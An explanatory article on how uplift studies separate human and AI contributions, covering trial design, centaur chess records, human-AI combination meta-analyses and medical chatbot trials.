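# Separating human and model contributions when measuring AI uplift

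## What does an uplift study measure?

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI model changes people's performance on a task. Researchers give two comparable groups the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the scores. Most current studies concern large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some examine benefits, such as faster programming or better medical decisions. Others examine misuse, including whether a model would help someone with little training make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. AI companies and governments increasingly use the results when deciding what safeguards a model needs.

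The word "uplift" has no agreed meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for such trials, lists several conflicting uses. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, use the word for any gain in human performance from AI. The UK AI Safety Institute ties it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for changes from one model version to the next. The useful definition for crediting people and models is causal. Uplift is the change in a person's performance caused by access to an AI model, relative to a stated comparison such as internet access only. This change can be zero or negative, which is why Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the label a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*.

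### Two arms and a difference

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomized controlled trials, the design used to test drugs. In such a trial, researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment arm, which gets the model, or a control arm, which does not. Both arms attempt the same task, and the researchers score an outcome. The uplift is the difference between the two arms' average scores.

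Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so researchers can attribute a gap at the end to the intervention rather than to existing differences, as *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains in its glossary. If people chose for themselves whether to use the model, those who were keen or good with computers might choose it, and they might have scored higher anyway.

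The laboratory trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), for example, followed 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for eight weeks as they worked on five tasks that together model a genetic engineering procedure. The researchers gave everyone four hours of LLM training, then randomly assigned each person to the Internet arm or the LLM arm. The Internet arm could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. The LLM arm could also use the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone worked on laptops that the researchers supplied, and the Internet arm's laptops blocked LLMs.

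That blocking matters because the uplift depends on what the control arm may use. Search engines now put AI-written answers at the top of the page, and control participants can go home and ask a chatbot. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, warns about both and notes that some researchers limit the control arm to the kind of online resources available in 2023. One expert in Paskov and colleagues pointed out that a control arm always has some technology, so the estimate is always relative to it. For example, programmers had autocomplete before they had the coding assistant Copilot.

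Researchers randomize access to the model rather than use of it, so a participant in the treatment arm who never opens the model still counts towards the treatment average. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore separates the effect of offering access from the effect among participants who use the model.

The result can be a difference or a ratio. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer a ratio in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They define the uplift ratio as U = HAI / H, where HAI is how well people perform with the model and H is how well people perform without it. A ratio of 1 means the model had no effect. If people without the model score zero, the ratio goes to infinity, which they treat as a sign that the model has given people an ability they lacked altogether.

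### Where the operator enters

Uplift depends on the operator as well as the model, even though the researchers varied only the model. The model affects the outcome only through the operator, the person who chooses the question, prompts the model, judges its answer and acts on it.

A medical trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, shows performance falling at two of these. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of a patient's symptoms and asked which conditions might be responsible and what the patient should do. Participants in three treatment arms were each given an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and those in the control arm used whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time.

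In conversation with participants, the same models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, which is the loss at prompting. Of 30 transcripts the researchers sampled, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. The loss at judging was larger. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers contained a relevant condition, although the models had suggested one about twice as often. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with about 39% of those participants listed at the end, so participants were hardly better than random selection at picking out the good suggestions. The control arm listed a relevant condition more often than any of the three treatment arms. The trial found no significant difference in how well participants chose a course of action.

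The two leaks are the study's useful findings. These models are old by current standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a patient would get from a chatbot today.

Choosing the question is an even earlier step. Tests of a model on its own normally begin with a clearly stated problem, but a real patient may open with a vague message or a wrong guess. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) call this the preformulation gap in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. In a small demonstration, they gave newer models opening messages such as "leg sore maybe pulled it", where later messages pointed to a possible blood clot. With no special instructions, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions in 9 of 12 runs. With a short instruction to ask first, they did so in none, but they still did not reliably ask for the decisive fact. Twelve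 runs on four scripts are too few to say much about how often this happens, but they suggest that the operator's and model's shares of the work can shift, because a model that asks good questions can partly make up for an operator who doesn't know what to mention.

Written tests don't measure whether people can carry out the answer. In the laboratory trial, participants had to do the work themselves, so they needed more than a correct protocol on the screen.

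Operators differ at all four points, and they differ in two separable skills. Solo skill is how well a person does the task without AI. Collaboration skill is the part of a person's performance with AI that solo skill does not predict.

### Adding the model on its own

The two-arm design does not test the model by itself. That requires a model-alone arm, in which the model does the task with no human operator, only a fixed prompt or agent setup (software that lets the model use tools and take several steps). Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this arm as one of three minimum conditions, partly to catch cases where the "assisted" person merely passed on the model's output.

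With all three conditions, researchers can distinguish two kinds of success. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments), supplies the standard terms. Augmentation means that the person and model together do better than the person alone (U > 1). Synergy means that together they do better than either alone (S > 1, where S = HAI / max(H, AI) and AI is the model-alone score). An ordinary uplift study can show augmentation but not synergy, because it has no model-alone condition. Most research also lacks this condition. In the latest pooled analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, only 171 of 1,955 measured effects came with a model-alone comparison.

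To see what the extra arm adds, suppose researchers recruit novices and experts, randomize each group separately, and also run the model alone on the same task.

**Invented figures: share of attempts that succeed**

| | Without the model | With the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
| Experts | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| Model alone | – | 60% | – |

The same model has produced two uplifts that differ by 10 points. This difference is the interaction, the amount by which the model's effect varies between operators of different skill. Novices gain more by ratio (4 against 1.5), so which group benefits more depends on the scale. An interaction can be strong enough to change the sign of the effect, as in expertise reversal, where help that improves a novice's performance worsens an expert's.

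Both groups show augmentation, but only the experts show synergy, because their 75% with the model is higher than both their own 50% without it and the model's 60% alone. The novices score 20% with the model, 40 points below the model alone. Real studies find similar results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on written biology tasks in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, but the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

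If the researchers had pooled equal numbers of novices and experts, success would have risen from 27.5% to 47.5%, an uplift of 20 points that describes neither group. With nine novices to every expert, the uplift would have been 16 points. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from recruitment. Pooling equal numbers would also hide the synergy, since 47.5% is below 60%.

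The 60% also needs some care, because a model-alone score depends on both the model and the setup built for it. Getting a model to show its best performance on a task, through prompts, tools or repeated attempts, is called elicitation. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its safety policy page that some of its evaluations up to October 2024 lacked the basic elicitation techniques of best-of-N (taking several answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model write out its reasoning first). It judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. If better elicitation raised the invented model's score from 60% to 80% and the experts stayed at 75%, their synergy would disappear without any change in the experts or the model.

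### Three questions that people run together

Suppose one of the novices succeeds with the model's help. The question "What did the model contribute?" could mean any of three things.

The control arm shows how often similar people succeed without the model, here 5% of the time. It can't show what a particular person would have done without the model, because nobody can observe the same person attempting the same task at the same moment both with and without help.

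Only the model-alone arm shows what the model would do without the person, and here its success rate is 60%. Subtracting the control arm's success rate from the treatment arm's gives 15 points, which is how much access to the model helps novices. That difference doesn't estimate the model's own success rate.

Measuring what another person would do with the model takes a second treatment arm with different operators, and a second control arm if the question is about their uplift. Randomizing the novices more carefully would not help, because randomization balances the groups within a study but doesn't change who is in it. Researchers can randomize access to the model, so each uplift in the table is a clean causal estimate. The 10-point interaction, however, is a comparison between two populations, because researchers cannot randomize expertise. Experts will also differ from novices in age,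 patience and familiarity with the tools, so skill may not be the whole reason for the interaction.

A person's uplift may also change as they gain experience with AI. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner with generative AI might show little uplift now but succeed after six months of practice. Another complained that studies conflate how well people use AI today with how well they would do with a released model after several years of learning to use it, which is what safety decisions often depend on.

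### Dangerous in whose hands, and able to do what

The distinction matters for claims that a model is dangerous, because these usually specify who is using it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the capability levels at which the company requires stronger safeguards. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human intervention once connected to equipment. These conditions correspond to the novice, expert and model-alone rows of the table, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. For example, a trial that finds little uplift among novices provides little evidence about whether the model meets the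 expert condition.

In 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cybersecurity capabilities in a new model. Its framework defines that level by what a model can do with tools and no human intervention, or when given only a high-level goal. A trial of assisted people, however large, would be the wrong way to test for that level because it measures what people can do with the model's help.

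The novice row can also mislead readers about novices. On a written task, a novice who pasted in the whole question and copied out the answer would presumably score near 60%, so the 20% reflects how these novices happened to use the model. Advising novices to do this might triple their score. A laboratory bench task has no such shortcut, and the gap might be much harder to close.

Published figures often omit the information readers need to tell these cases apart. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations on harmful tasks, four of which give no sample size. One entry is a ratio of 2.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on drafting plans to acquire bioweapons. That ratio alone could mean a rise from 4% to 10% or from 40% to 100%.

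The other kind of claim is that a model "can do" something. If the experts in the invented study published their successes, a reader might conclude that the model can do the task 75% of the time, but the model alone succeeds 60% of the time. Dividing the experts' 75% between them and the model is harder, and the table is not enough to do it. A reader who saw only the novices' results would wrongly conclude that the model mostly cannot do the task. Many capability claims rest on even less evidence than either group's results. They rest on a curated output, which is one shown as evidence of capability after people chose it from several, chose the task, or edited or steered the work. Such an output comes with no control arm or model-alone arm, and often no count of the failed attempts.

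## What did centaur chess show about human and machine contributions?

Centaur chess, also called advanced chess or freestyle chess, lets players consult a computer during the game. It dates from the 1990s, so it offers a much longer record of people working with machines than LLM studies do, and every game has an exact result. Most players also have a published Elo rating, which measures their solo skill. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 0.64, and a lead of 400 predicts 0.91.

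Chess programs, known as engines, take the place of the model here, and the player is the operator.

### León, 1998

Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-ranked player, was promoting centaur chess by December 1996 and first played it against Veselin Topalov of Bulgaria in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each player had a PC with a chess engine and a database of past games. They drew 3–3, with two wins each and two draws (Hartston, *Chess* newspaper column, 15 June 1998).

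The draw was surprising because Kasparov had recently beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. Hartston gave that score on 7 May, at least five weeks before León finished. The Independent's *Games* also gives 4–0 and places the match in Sofia. Frederic Friedel's account in ChessBase's *The Sunday treat* (2010) gives 5–1, but the contemporary reports are better evidence. In a 2010 essay, Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

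That may well be right, but two short matches are weak evidence for it. Kasparov won six of the ten games across both. If those wins had been spread at random over the ten games, he would have won all four Sofia games about 7% of the time (15 of 210 possible selections). The Sofia score also overstated his superiority, since Topalov had a winning move in the third game but was very short of time and blundered instead. In León, Kasparov led 2½–1½ after four games, according to The Independent (1998), so he would have won both matches if León had been as short as Sofia.

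Besides computers, the players had more time in León, with an hour each per game compared with 25 minutes in Sofia, and extra time also prevents blunders. After the León match, Kasparov won a five-minute play-off in which neither man had time to use a computer (Polhill, 1998, in *Chess*). This fits Kasparov's explanation, but it was only one game.

Even a longer pair of matches would have measured only how the gap between the two men changed, not uplift, because both had engines in León. If the gap did shrink, Topalov gained more from the engine than Kasparov did, which is an interaction in the sense used earlier. The score cannot show how much the engine improved either man's play, or whether either man with an engine played better than the engine alone.

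In a second León match, in 1999, Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1. Friedel attributed the result to Karpov's inexperience with the computer, and considered Anand one of the most competent users of ChessBase's software anywhere. But Anand had also recently been ranked second in the world, so his chess ability may explain the result as much as his skill with the software. León dropped computer assistance in 2003, according to ChessBase's *A hand for Topalov*.

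### The amateurs who won in 2005

The most famous result in centaur chess comes from a 2005 freestyle tournament on Playchess.com, where teams could use any combination of people and machines. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, about 50 teams entered the qualifier, and nine advanced to a main event with grandmasters and leading computer teams. Each side had 60 minutes per game plus 15 seconds a move.

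A team called ZackS won the final 2½–1½ against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who worked with a colleague rated above 2600. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) revealed that ZackS were two amateurs from New Hampshire. Steven Cramton, a school sports coach, had a US rating of 1685. Zackary Stephen, a database administrator, was rated 1381, according to the team. Some of the grandmasters in the event were rated about 1,000 points higher. The Elo formula predicts that a player facing a gap that large will score about 0.003 points per game, equivalent to one win in three hundred games.

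The pair described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary PCs, mostly running the engines Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each move, they shortlisted candidates, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from what the engines agreed on. They divided the candidates between them and explored each one in depth. When one of them found a strong continuation, they examined it together and compared the engines' evaluations. They also knew which kinds of position each engine evaluated poorly.

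Kasparov's reading of this became much better known than the games. He wrote that a weak human with a machine and a "better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and an "inferior process". If so, the person contributed by organising the work, and chess skill mattered much less.

The team's own report supports some other explanations for the win, including opening preparation. Three of the four games in the final were draws, so the third game decided the match. In it, ZackS played an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games on the site's engine server. The sharp sixteenth move came from a correspondence game (one played by post or online over months) that Stephen had found earlier. ZackS did not leave their preparation until move 18. By then they had more time on their clock than at the start, and Stephen thought that Black might already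 be lost in practice. This was skilled human work, but much of it took place before the tournament, and it drew on a knowledge of openings that a rating of 1381 does not reflect.

Luck also played some part. In an earlier match ZackS were, by their own account, "on the edge of defeat, probably even lost". There is also a selection effect, because so many teams entered that one was likely to do surprisingly well, and people retell surprising results. They seldom mention that grandmasters led the other three semifinalists.

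Computing power is a less convincing explanation, because the team's machines were modest and the supercomputer Hydra was eliminated earlier. Still, running several engines and looking harder wherever they disagree is a form of elicitation, and a script could do part of it. A team of three PCs and such a script would have shown how much Cramton and Stephen added, but no such team is on record.

The human players certainly influenced the play. At move 23 of the decisive game, nearly every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first, but the players moved their queen instead because they thought it would force Black's queen onto a worse square. It is hard to tell whether the queen move was better from a single game that they were already winning.

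The weakest part of Kasparov's claim is that the grandmasters' process was "inferior". He doesn't describe how they worked with their machines, so the main evidence that their process was worse is that they lost. The tournament shows that two players with low solo skill could win using the engines of 2005. Finding out whether high solo skill helped would take far more games.

### Did ordinary chess skill predict centaur results?

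For *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) collected data from every official centaur and engine tournament held up to 2017. They identified 112 players who belonged to the international chess federation and gathered the same players' conventional tournament games from 2000 onwards. Their main analysis covers 4,929 conventional games, 905 centaur games and 122 engine games. In an engine game the program chooses every move, but a person still selects the engine, tunes its settings and supplies its opening database.

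Their main model is a multinomial logistic regression, which estimates the odds of each result against a baseline, here a draw. For wins it has the form

log(P(win) / P(draw)) = a + b × (player's Elo) + c × (opponent's Elo) + controls,

and a matching equation covers losses. The controls include age, the colour of the pieces, the time limit and the year. If chess skill helps people who have engines, b should be clearly positive for wins in centaur games.

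It was close to zero. The table converts the coefficients into the effect of 200 extra Elo points.

**Results by format, from Krakowski and colleagues**

| | Games ending in a draw | Odds of a win rather than a draw, with 200 more Elo points | Odds of a loss rather than a draw, with 200 more Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 39% | × 2.6 | × 0.45 |
| Centaur | 54% | × 1.02 | × 0.84 |
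| Engine | 77% | too few games to say | too few games to say |

In conventional chess, a player one standard deviation stronger (183 points) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur chess, the same advantage had no detectable effect on winning, though it reduced the chance of losing by about 2 percentage points, compared with 16 in conventional chess. Because failing to detect an effect doesn't prove there is none, the researchers also ran a Bayesian comparison of statistical models with and without an effect of chess skill. The comparison favoured the models without one strongly enough for the researchers to conclude that chess skill made no material difference.

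The engine's own rating did not predict results either. This is weak evidence about how much engines contributed, because the best ones were free or cheap and available to everyone. A resource that all the competitors share cannot explain why one beats another, however much it improves their play. Engines did improve play. Serious errors, as judged by a later and stronger engine, occurred in centaur games at 0.16 times the rate in conventional games.

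A player's record in earlier centaur games did predict centaur results. A player one standard deviation higher on that measure was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win. Using past results to predict future ones is circular, so Krakowski and colleagues also tried a measure that does not include results, the number of different engines a person had used in earlier tournaments. People who had used more engines lost less often. So some players were persistently better at this kind of chess, for reasons that their ordinary ratings did not capture. Evidence from other tasks is also needed to tell whether this is a separate skill.

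Another worry is that strong players stopped entering. The average centaur player was rated 2,462 in 2005 and 1,928 in 2014. But repeating the analysis on 2005 to 2008 alone, when the field was still strong, gave the same result. This is slightly at odds with the 2005 tournament, where three of the four semifinalists were grandmaster teams, but hundreds of games should count for more than one knockout tournament.

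The study covers games between centaurs and games between engines, but none between a centaur and an engine running unattended. That comparison matters most for separating the human's contribution from the engine's. The fall in errors is evidence of augmentation, but testing for synergy would require the missing comparison.

### What was left for the human as engines improved

The best evidence of synergy comes from the early years. In Kasparov's account of 2005, teams of humans and machines dominated the strongest computers, and a strong player with a fairly weak laptop beat Hydra. A plausible reason is the horizon effect, which limited engines of the time because they searched only a certain number of moves ahead and missed whatever lay just beyond. A person could see that a plan would work twenty moves later and use the engine to check that no single step was a blunder. ZackS listed getting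 past the horizon among their main strengths.

As engines searched deeper and judged positions better, such opportunities became rarer. Krakowski and colleagues say that players shifted their attention from choosing moves to choosing and tuning the engine. People could still be creative there, for example by picking settings to exploit a weakness in the opponent's program. But despite an extensive search, the researchers found no source explaining exactly how people add value in engine tournaments. They suggest that players may keep their settings secret.

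The Freestyle Battle of 2014 was one of the last big tests. Thirty entrants played each other once over two months, with no limit on resources. *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014) reports that the English player Anson Williams and a group of helpers, competing as Intagrand, won with 20½ points from 29 games, a point ahead of the field. Williams had been winning such events since 2007, and that record is much harder to attribute to luck than ZackS's single tournament. It could still reflect better hardware. The published standings do not separate centaurs from engines running unaided, so the victory shows that entrants differed, but not that the humans on the winning team made the difference.

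Engines then improved again. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which used a neural network to evaluate positions, beat the leading conventional engine, Stockfish, in laboratory tests. An open-source imitation followed within months, and by 2020 Stockfish also used a neural network.

People still disagree about whether humans contribute to the moves in correspondence chess, the slowest form of centaur chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines. A large share of top games end in draws. Some argue that humans now contribute nothing, because engines are so much stronger that a move no engine would consider is almost certainly a worse move. On this view, it makes sense to remove the person and spend the money on computing. Others argue that humans can still help when a plan extends further ahead than the engine searches. They cite a game in which the position was almost completely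 blocked and the only way to win was to manoeuvre until the opponent had to advance a pawn. An engine looking fewer than 30 moves ahead would have shuffled its pieces, but the player could see the aim and steer towards it.

The draws do not settle whether people still add anything, since elite human players also draw often and still differ in skill. But draws do limit how much a person can matter. If both sides' engines can already draw from almost any position, better human judgement will usually not change the result. The two camps could settle the question by playing a leading correspondence player's full setup against an untuned engine on the same hardware, with a novice entering the engine's moves. Until someone does, the most defensible reading is that people still add something in rare positions, and that computing power and patience account for most of the rest. Patience is also a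 human contribution, but not the kind Kasparov had in mind.

### How much a few engine moves are worth

It is easier to measure the reverse, how much an engine adds to a weaker player. Kasparov has said that between equal opponents even an occasional hint can decide a game. Keren (2026) tested something close to this in *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* by simulating games between two equally weak versions of Stockfish. A full-strength version could replace a few of White's moves.

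Without help, White scored an average of 0.51 per game, slightly over half because White moves first. Replacing one move at the right time raised the average to 0.67, and replacing two, three and four moves raised it to 0.77, 0.85 and 0.91. By the Elo formula, a score of 0.91 corresponds to a lead of 400 points.

Most of the gain came from intervening when the weak player was about to make a serious mistake. A single move by the strong engine at a random point raised White's score only to 0.512, and five moves at random points raised it only to 0.585. In Keren's setup, the strong engine chose when to intervene by comparing its own move with the moves the weak player would probably make. A person consulting an engine has to notice the danger unaided, and people are often unaware that they are about to blunder. The figures therefore indicate the value of good timing, but they are a poor guide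 to how well people would choose when to consult an engine.

These figures are also probably too high for human players, who waste good positions more often than engines do. Keren estimates the difference at about 0.08 points per game. Subtracting it would give a score of roughly 0.59 with one well-timed move and 0.83 with four, but nobody has yet run the experiment with people.

### What carries over to other tasks

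The human share of a joint result depends on how strong the machine is, so estimates of it go out of date as machines improve. In 2005 a centaur could outplay the best computers, but a decade or so later it was hard to say what the person contributed. With a better model, operators may gain more because the help is better, while their own skill accounts for less of the difference between them. The results of ZackS and the 112 players also give a reason to doubt that the best people at a task will always be the best at doing it with a machine.

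The human contribution eventually disappeared, but that result is much less safe to generalise. Chess has a fixed goal that players do not have to work out for themselves. Every game also has an exact score, so engines can improve by playing themselves millions of times, and an operator can check which of two engines is better by letting them play. Someone asking a chatbot about a vague pain has no fixed goal, no exact score and no similar way to check which of two chatbots is better.

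Engines are also much stronger than any human player. The players in the Krakowski data had an average rating of a little over 1,800, and their engines about 3,155. With a gap that large, 200 points of extra human skill can make little difference. An expert's corrections could help much more on a task where the model is about as good as the expert, or good at some parts and bad at others. Finally, anyone can play the move an engine chooses, whereas carrying out a laboratory protocol takes skill.

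## When does a person improve on the machine working alone?

Experiments on tasks other than chess have made hundreds of comparisons between a person working with a machine and the same machine working alone. The chess records contain no such comparison. In most of these experiments, the person sees the machine's answer and then makes the final decision, so the person can improve on the machine only by spotting its mistakes without rejecting too many of its correct answers.

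### Over-reliance, under-reliance and loss of practice

Psychologists who studied autopilots and industrial control rooms described the main difficulties long before LLMs existed. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished relying on automation too much, which they called "misuse", from relying on it too little, which they called "disuse". When the machine gives advice, misuse means accepting wrong advice and disuse means rejecting right advice. "Misuse" in this sense does not imply malicious intent.

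Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation tends to take over routine work and leave the operator to step in when something unusual happens, so the operator meets the hardest cases with the least recent practice. This loss of practice happens too slowly for a one-hour experiment to detect, but it could distort a later uplift study. If people get worse at working unaided, the control arm's score falls and the measured uplift rises, even though the model is no better.

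A person can make a good machine's results worse. For example, suppose a person and a machine each judge the same 100 cases.

**Invented figures: who gets which cases right**

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone right | 69 | 6 |
| Person alone wrong | 21 | 4 |

Out of 100 cases, the machine gets 90 right and the person gets 75. At least one of them is right in 96, so the pair would score 96 if the person always knew whom to trust. Suppose instead that the person accepts the machine's answer in only 11 of the 21 cases where only the machine is right, and wrongly accepts it in two of the six where only the person is right. Both are right in the other 69, so the pair scores 69 + 11 + 4 = 84. It loses ten cases to under-reliance and two to over-reliance. The pair does better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone, so this is augmentation without synergy.

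More generally, let a be the machine's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the person spoils. Then

pair accuracy = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c,

and the pair beats the machine only if c / s is greater than a / (1 − a). With a 90% accurate machine, the person has to correct errors at more than nine times the rate of spoiling right answers. With a 99% accurate machine, the ratio has to exceed 99. The person in the example manages 3.6, which would have improved a machine that was right 70% of the time. The same habits can therefore help a weak machine and harm a strong one.

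### The average over 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. From 5,126 papers they kept 74, with 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. They measured each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. This puts accuracy, error and quality on one scale, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

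**Pooled results from Vaccaro and colleagues (2024)**

| Person and AI together, compared with | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where the person was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
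| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, AI helped people, but the stronger partner would have done better alone. The measured benefit of AI help may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers' tests suggested that journals favour studies in which AI helps. The tests showed no sign of this bias in the comparison with the stronger partner.

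Whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone made the largest difference. One experiment in the collection shows this especially clearly because it kept the design, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same across several tasks. Participants detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Participants identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. To get from 73% to 90%, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes (17 of every 27).

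Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. This is a plausible hypothesis, since the knowledge that lets someone identify a bird also lets them notice when the AI has misidentified it, but the pooled data include only scores, not the reasons for them. If it is right, solo skill helps people in advice-taking tasks both to answer correctly themselves and to decide when to follow the AI. Centaur chess players were far weaker than their engines, so they resemble the hotel-review judges more than the bird-watchers, which may be why their solo skill mattered so little.

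The type of task also mattered, but there is less evidence for this. In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, and in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks. Their average gain was not significantly different from zero, but it was significantly different from the average loss in decision tasks. Creation tasks may have done better because they are easier to divide, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine detail. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each make the whole decision, and one answer has to be discarded. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, which is too few to establish whether this works better.

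Two popular remedies, showing people the AI's confidence and showing them an explanation of its answer, each made no significant difference to how the person and the AI performed together.

Most of these systems were older classifiers rather than LLMs, so the result might be out of date. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues repeated the exercise in *AutoAnalysis* with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier collection. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Without the eight outlying experiments, the second figure shrinks to −0.20 but remains clearly negative. Pairs did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over the person alone, although the researchers treat all such patterns as exploratory.

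AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Two largely separate collections agree, which is better evidence than either alone. Still, the update includes only peer-reviewed work, so it lags behind the models people now use.

Comparing a pair with its better partner makes the pair look worse than it might in practice. Researchers identify the better partner after seeing the scores, but someone choosing between a doctor and a chatbot has to guess which is better. For that person, the pair might be a sensible choice even if it never does as well as the better partner.

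### Did people have a chance to learn?

The most serious objection is that the experiments gave people little opportunity to discover when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 74 papers from the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on their answers. Only ten studies gave participants the correct answers as they went along. In the other 64, people could tell that the AI was good at a task, such as hotel reviews, only if they were already good at it themselves.

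The researchers then compared the effects with and without this feedback. Against the better partner, the average effect was −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it, but neither was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with an average effect of −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. That makes sense if explanations merely sound convincing until people have seen which kinds accompany wrong answers.

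This is a good objection to the broad conclusion that people cannot improve on a stronger machine, but it is weaker evidence that feedback produces synergy. None of the studies randomly varied whether participants got feedback, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. The gain with both feedback and explanations is based on 24 effect sizes, and its interval, −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. One paper, Bansal and colleagues' *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), supplied at least a third of the feedback results. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly. In three studies with records of each case, they did find that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI when the available information allowed it.

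The average loss still applies to people who take advice from an unfamiliar system without finding out whether it was correct. Many real users are in that position. For example, a patient who decides not to see a doctor may never learn whether the chatbot's reassurance was right.

### Patients and physicians with a chatbot

The medical trial by Bean and colleagues shows how large the gap can be between a model working alone and a member of the public using it. The models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but participants using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. Some of the loss came from how participants described the case, and some from how they judged the replies. The control group, who mostly relied on search engines and their own knowledge, had 1.76 times the LLM users' odds of naming a relevant condition. When choosing a course of action, such as staying at home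 or calling an ambulance, the models alone averaged 56.3%, while participants using them scored below 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

Both the models and the participants contributed to this loss. Two participants described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room. In two other conversations, the model's first suggestion was correct, but it added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. Some participants asked only narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. Participants opened 16 of the sampled conversations with incomplete information and added further symptoms later in only seven of those.

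The model-alone score also reflects some human work. Three doctors wrote the scenarios, and the models received the complete text with the relevant facts already selected. When Bean and colleagues instead had an LLM play the patient and hold the conversation, the simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. A large part of the model-alone score therefore depended on receiving the full case at once. The simulated patients were a poor substitute for people, since they did well on different scenarios than the human participants did.

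Even physicians using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The study randomized 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, compared with a median of 76% for physicians who had GPT-4 and 74% for those who didn't. The adjusted difference between the two groups of physicians was 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8.

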